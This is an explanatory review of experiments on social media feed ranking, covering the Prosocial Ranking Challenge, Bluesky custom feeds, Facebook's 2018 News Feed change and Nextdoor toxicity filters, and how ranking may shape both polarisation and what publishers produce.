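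The rise on X suggests that its own ranking wasn't maximising desktop use, but it doesn't show that people were happier with the new feeds. Participants' reports of their recent experiences on the platforms became slightly worse overall, by 0.038 SD. The index combined two good experiences (meaningful connections and learning something useful) with two bad ones (being personally affected in a negative way and seeing content that was bad for the world), so the overall figure doesn't show which of these changed.

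### What happened when researchers added news

The added-news ranking directly tested posts from unfollowed sources. The researchers selected 95 news outlets that two rating organisations considered reliable. They drew half of the added posts from moderate outlets and a quarter each from left- and right-leaning ones. The system picked stories similar to posts that had recently appeared in the user's feed, so the sources were new to the feed but the topics were usually familiar. Added stories could make up at most 15% of the posts a person saw in a day.

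This ranking produced the largest estimated reduction in polarisation and worsened people's experiences the most. It was the only one designed mainly to improve knowledge of the news, but it did not significantly affect how well people could tell true headlines from false ones.

The researchers suggest that negative news may have upset people, or that the changes may have removed posts they valued. The second explanation fits the stereotype-breaking ranking better, because the news ranking removed no posts. The stories it added could still have pushed some posts too far down for people to reach.

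The effect on polarisation is similar to that in an earlier experiment by Levy (2021), where asking Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side reduced polarisation by about 0.03 SD. Levy's participants knew they were adding opposing sources, whereas the later experiment added a mixture automatically, so the similar results make it less likely that either was a fluke.

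### Dropouts, desktop feeds and null results

Many people dropped out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. More than 250,000 started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Just before the election, 5,700 answered a follow-up survey, and 3,739 answered the last one in January. The researchers had originally hoped for up to about 12,000 responses to that last survey.

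People completed the follow-up surveys at similar rates whichever feed they had, so there is no clear sign that dropouts distorted the comparison between groups. But those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested in the payment, so the results may not apply to people who would remove an extension after a few days.

The extension worked only in the Chrome browser on computers, so participants' phone feeds stayed the same. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. They actively used the three platforms in the browser for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day, but just over half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The altered feeds were therefore probably a small part of what many of them saw, and changing phone feeds as well might have had larger effects, good or bad.

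The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. The margin of error for well-being ran from about −0.04 to +0.03 SD, so even a modest average effect of these particular changes is unlikely. The estimate for news knowledge is less precise, with a margin of about −0.11 to +0.07 SD. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the researchers had registered this as a secondary outcome.

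### Custom feeds on Bluesky

Outside researchers can't fully control how X or Facebook ranks posts, but anyone can build a feed on Bluesky. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment, led by William Brady and published in *Nature*, with 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed modelled on X's and Meta's, or a "diversified" feed. The diversified feed favoured constructive posts and ranked posts lower if they were toxic or came from people who post extremely often.

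The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile towards the other party. They may have been accurately describing what their feed showed them, and this doesn't mean that they became more hostile themselves. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The feed had no significant effect on how they posted, liked or shared.

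The diversified feed contained less toxic content than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, the two rankings that significantly lowered people's experience scores both inserted posts from outside sources. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement-based feed themselves, so the figures don't measure how much outrage X or Facebook adds.

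### Differences that could reconcile the results

| Experiment | Platform and year | What changed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed | 3 months | No detectable effect on attitudes |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | Fewer reshares | 3 months | No detectable effect on attitudes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | No detectable effect on attitudes |
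| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | On: views 0.12 SD more conservative. Off: no significant effect. No change in affective polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, published 2025 | Hostile posts moved up or down | 10 days | Polarisation 2.1 points lower when hostile posts moved down |
| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Polarisation 0.027 SD lower, slightly worse experiences |
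| Northwestern University | Bluesky, 2024 | Three custom feeds | 8 weeks | Engagement-based feed made others seem more hostile |

Some of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from comparing different changes to the feed. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and on X in 2023, switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Only the X experiment also tested switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one, which changed people's views on policies and current events. Those views may be easier to shift than feelings about the parties.

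Most of the experiments that did reduce affective polarisation targeted hostile posts more directly. A chronological feed still contains hostile posts from the accounts a user follows, and reducing like-minded sources on Facebook lowered the share of uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81%, or about one fewer uncivil post a day. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of hostile posts in the feed, as did one of the two rankings that significantly reduced polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The other ranking added news and didn't target hostility, so targeting hostility can't be the whole explanation.

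Platforms also differ in how much of their content is political. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with 6.9% for the median Facebook user in 2020. The two figures come from different classification software, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A change to the ranking can therefore affect far more political posts on X. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the estimated fall in polarisation was only 0.015 SD, and not significant, among people who hadn't used X on their computers before the experiment. That group was smaller, so the difference could be due to chance.

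An experiment that reports "no measurable effect" and one that reports a "significant" effect may have found similar results. Across their main measures, Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but not a change as small as 0.027 SD. This explanation fits affective polarisation less well, because they calculated that they could detect a change as small as 0.019 SD within their sample. Their estimates for Facebook users in general were less precise.

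Unlike people who switch to a chronological feed, people who stop using a platform no longer see posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point out that paying people to leave Facebook in a 2018 experiment reduced political polarisation. This fits their explanation, but people who leave a platform also gain free time and lose access to everything else on it.

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users. As Milli and colleagues note about the chronological-feed experiment, such a design can't capture effects that appear only when a new ranking changes what other people post.

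## Effects on what gets published

Experiments that change a few thousand feeds measure how people react to a different selection of posts, but not whether ranking changes what gets posted. Politicians, news outlets and other authors can see which of their posts do well and may produce more of whatever ranking rewards, which then reaches everyone. Hostile and low-quality material tends to attract more engagement, and experiments suggest that at least some authors respond to rewards. There is much less evidence that a ranking change altered what publishers produced, and it comes mainly from Facebook's internal documents about a 2018 ranking change.

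### Ranking as a selection environment

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, argues that research has focused on readers' beliefs and missed how feed algorithms affect the supply of misinformation. In what Clementson calls a "selection environment", ranking rewards some messages, authors learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes.

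The commentary argues that the mixed results of the Facebook, Instagram and X experiments on political attitudes are compatible with serious harm to the supply of information. This is correct, because those experiments measured effects on readers, but for the same reason they aren't evidence that the supply changed. The inference that it did holds only if ranking rewards particular kinds of post, authors respond to the reward, and their responses change total output.

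The mix of published posts can change even if no author changes style. Suppose 10% of posts are hostile, and the people who write them, encouraged by their success, post 10% more each month than the month before, while everyone else posts at the same rate. Hostile posts would make up about 26% of the total after a year and 52% after two years.

Törnberg (2026), in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, applies similar reasoning to politics, arguing that "no politician is ordered to become outrageous" but that outrageous politicians become more successful. Törnberg compares this with earlier media, such as radio, which suited Franklin Roosevelt's intimate style of speaking. These examples make the idea plausible, but much else changed with each new medium.

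### Why experiments on individuals miss it

Suppose years of engagement-based ranking have led outlets to raise the hostile share of their posts from 10% to 15%. Ranking also selects hostile posts slightly more often than others, so they make up 18% of a ranked feed. Comparing this in an experiment with a chronological feed, where the share is 15%, would show a difference of 3 percentage points. The full effect of ranking is 8 points, because without it outlets would have kept the hostile share at 10%.

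The experiment wouldn't reverse the change in output either. If an outlet has a million readers on a platform and 100 of them are in the experiment, losing all 100 would reduce that audience by 0.01%, which would give its editors no reason to change what they publish.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give other reasons why the effect on society isn't simply the sum of the effects on individuals. One is that people influence each other. In an earlier Facebook experiment, users could tell friends they had voted and see how many others had done so. This produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends, so counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

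Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that individual trials usually understate social effects, but accept that the error can go the other way. For example, if ranking discouraged outlets from publishing spam, the trials would miss that benefit. An experiment's inability to detect an effect is also not evidence that the effect exists.

### Which posts get more engagement

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed more than 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each extra word referring to the opposing political side was associated with about 67% more shares, so a post with two such words would get nearly three times as many shares as one with none. This is a correlation, and some of it may reflect the news itself, since a scandal in one party gives the other party something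 to write about and readers a reason to share it.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by randomly varying how many toxic posts 4,120 survey participants saw. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for doing so.

*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, published in 2025, compared X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. It covered over 10 million posts collected in January 2024, according to PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news*. Conservative news got more engagement than liberal news on mostly conservative platforms, and the reverse was true on mostly liberal ones. But on all seven platforms, a person's links to lower-quality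 news got more engagement on average than the same person's links to higher-quality news. High-quality news still got far more engagement in total, because people posted much more of it.

The pattern also appeared where no algorithm ranked the posts. Authors would therefore have some incentive to post low-quality news even if every feed were chronological. Ranking could strengthen that incentive by giving posts that do well early a larger audience, but a comparison between platforms can't measure how much.

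### Whether authors respond to rewards

Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, argue that likes can get users into the habit of sharing interesting but inaccurate posts. They propose adding a "Trust" button. In experiments, users gave more Trusts to accurate posts than to inaccurate ones. People who received this feedback later shared accurate posts more often and interesting but inaccurate ones less often. This supports the idea that authors adapt, and suggests that how they adapt depends on what a platform rewards. The participants were ordinary users choosing what to share, though, so the experiments did not test how newsrooms or parties decide what to produce.

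A study of Facebook comments suggests otherwise. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) describe a comparison of comments that Facebook's software removed with others that it only hid. Removal, which came with a notice to the commenter, made commenters less likely to post similar comments. Hiding had no significant effect, perhaps because commenters didn't realise that fewer people could see their comments. A newspaper that checks its traffic every hour would notice a loss of readers much sooner than a commenter would.

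### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which meant less news from publishers and more posts that provoked comments. According to a press report in the record of a House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2021), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. But company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

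The most direct evidence that producers adapted comes from their own accounts. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, parties in the EU, Taiwan and India said in a 2019 internal report that the change to Facebook's News Feed had "forced them to skew negative". Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, said staff felt "pressure to make bad content" because junk science and disturbing news were what spread.

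These people knew why they had changed their posts, which outsiders can only guess from data. But they had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed had built its business on going viral there, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its attacks on opponents. The published accounts don't count negative posts before and after the change, so they can't show how large the shift was or how many publishers made it.

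Most of the outside data measure engagement rather than what outlets publish. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) cites figures from the tracking company NewsWhip in which articles on divisive topics did better after the change. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) also measures engagement with popular news sites, from 2017 to 2020. More shares for divisive articles are evidence that outlets were rewarded more for publishing them, but outlets might have been publishing the same mix as before.

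Another study found that users shared local Republican parties' posts twice as much as local Democratic parties' posts in 2019, although the Democrats posted more often (UPI, 2022). The gap opened towards the end of 2018, many months after Facebook's announcement and around the midterm elections. In Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, one of the researchers said they couldn't establish the cause without the algorithm itself.

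A later change suggests that output doesn't always follow rewards closely. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to news on Facebook fell by 78% over that period, and that a reduced supply of news didn't explain the drop. Outlets therefore didn't cut their posting in proportion to the lost attention. But posting a link takes almost no effort, so the number of posts is a poor guide to whether outlets changed their stories.

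### An experiment that hid toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also tested whether seeing less hostility changes what people write. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. After recording everyone's activity for two weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them for six weeks, without telling them.

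Software estimated what share of people would call each post or comment toxic, and the extension hid anything above 30%. (In a summary for ProMarket, one of the researchers gives the threshold as 20%.) The extension hid 6.6% of items and reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9.2%) |
| Active time on YouTube | −0.6 minutes a day (−6.8%) |
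| Active time on Twitter | −0.4 minutes a day (not significant) |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (−27%) |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (−6%) |
| Time on 38 other websites | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
| Average toxicity of users' own Facebook posts and comments | −30% |
| Average toxicity of users' own tweets | −25% |

The extension never hid participants' own posts, so their audiences could react as before. A change in audience reactions therefore doesn't explain why participants' posts became less toxic. Participants may have copied the calmer tone around them, or they may have had fewer insults to answer. In either case, changing a person's feed changed what they published for others, which a survey of their attitudes would not detect.

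### Two trials on Nextdoor found no such effect

Grüning and Katsaros tested filters on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in two trials with 100,000 users each. In the first, in 2022, the filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because it did not act until another user had reported a comment. In the second, which began in November 2023, the filter scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither filter significantly changed how often people visited, how much they read or posted, or how much offensive content they created.

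The second filter had much less to hide than the browser extension, so the 95% figure does not show that it was stronger. The published averages imply that it removed roughly one in every 1,000 posts and comments that people would have seen, compared with about one in 15 for the extension. Nextdoor set a stricter threshold for what counted as toxic, and its members use their real names and addresses, which may discourage abuse.

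The result on users' own posts is also less conclusive than the sample size suggests. Offensive comments were so rare that a 25% fall would have been a change of only about 0.01 SD, and the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only effects of 0.02 SD or more. Most other members could also still see the offensive posts that people in the filtered group wrote, so the trial didn't test what happens when hostile authors lose their audience.

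### What platforms stand to lose

Losing 2.3 advertisements a day costs Facebook about 1.5 cents per user, at the 2022 advertising price of $6.72 per thousand views that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used. For 100 million similar users, this would be about $1.5 million a day. The participants were heavy desktop users, so the loss from an average user could be quite different.

Much of the time they no longer spent on the three platforms went to other sites, especially social media such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose business to competitors that don't, while society benefits from the calmer posts. This gives each platform a reason to hide fewer toxic posts than would be best for everyone.

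Lower engagement doesn't show that users were worse off. In the survey experiment, people seemed to want more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, although the evidence was suggestive. Swearing made no significant difference to how much they wanted, and participants found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version.

Kalra (2024) reports a much larger loss of engagement from an experiment with 5 million users of a video app in India. Replacing the personalised feed with random posts reduced exposure to posts attacking minorities by 27% and use of the app by 35%. But random selection also removed other posts that suited users' tastes, so the 35% drop does not measure the effect of removing hateful posts alone.

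The commercial conflict may also depend on what replaces the hostile posts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, moving constructive posts up and hostile ones down reduced time on Facebook but increased it on X, and Nextdoor's filters didn't reduce use.

### Audience demand, events and competition

Publishers had reasons to be sensational long before ranked feeds existed. Readers may want such material, as the results from platforms without ranking suggest. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a later version of the Indian study, found that when users saw fewer toxic posts, their sharing of them fell by less than their viewing did. For example, someone who used to see five toxic posts and share two might now see two and share one. Some users also searched for such posts, although the study suggests that this wasn't the main reason sharing fell by less.

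Political events can produce the same trend. An election gives parties more reason to attack each other and readers more reason to care. Facebook defended its 2018 change partly by arguing that partisan divisions were much older, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Those divisions could explain much of the hostility in parties' posts, but not why parties told Facebook that its change had affected them.

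Competition among outlets is harder to separate from ranking, because the two can reinforce each other. If ten newspapers compete for the same readers, one that chooses calm headlines may lose traffic to the other nine under any system, and engagement-based ranking could increase that loss. A small change in ranking might then have little effect on any one newspaper until its competitors changed too.

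### Experiments on whole communities

A better experiment would change the ranking for whole communities, so that most of an author's audience gets the same version. A platform could choose 100 towns, stop rewarding hostile replies in a random half of them, and track what local newspapers and politicians posted for a year or more. If their posts became less hostile than those in the other towns, national events couldn't explain the difference, because they would affect both groups. If readers' demand were the main cause, the posts would barely change. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers have already randomised Reddit communities and municipalities, and that platforms have long tested their own products on connected groups of users.

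Such experiments need a lot of data, because posts from the same town tend to resemble each other. A standard formula gives the number of independent posts that would be equally informative:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of posts, m is the number per town, and ρ is how alike posts from the same town are, from 0 (no more alike than any other posts) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 posts from each of 100 towns and a ρ of 0.05, the 100,000 posts provide about as much information as 1,960 independent posts. Adding towns provides much more information than collecting more posts from each town. National newspapers have readers in every town, so the design works best for local authors.

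Platforms could instead introduce a ranking change in different countries at different times. Researchers would compare the change in output where the new ranking had started with the change where it hadn't:

effect = (after − before, new ranking) − (after − before, old ranking)

If the hostile share of posts fell from 15% to 12% under the new ranking and from 15% to 14% under the old one, the estimated effect would be a fall of 2 percentage points. The platform would have to choose the order of countries at random, because if it started with those where an election had just finished, their posts might have become calmer anyway.

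A platform could test authors' responses directly by randomising authors instead of readers and removing the extra reach of hostile posts for half of the authors. Following the same authors over time would also show whether they changed their style or hostile authors posted less and others took their place.
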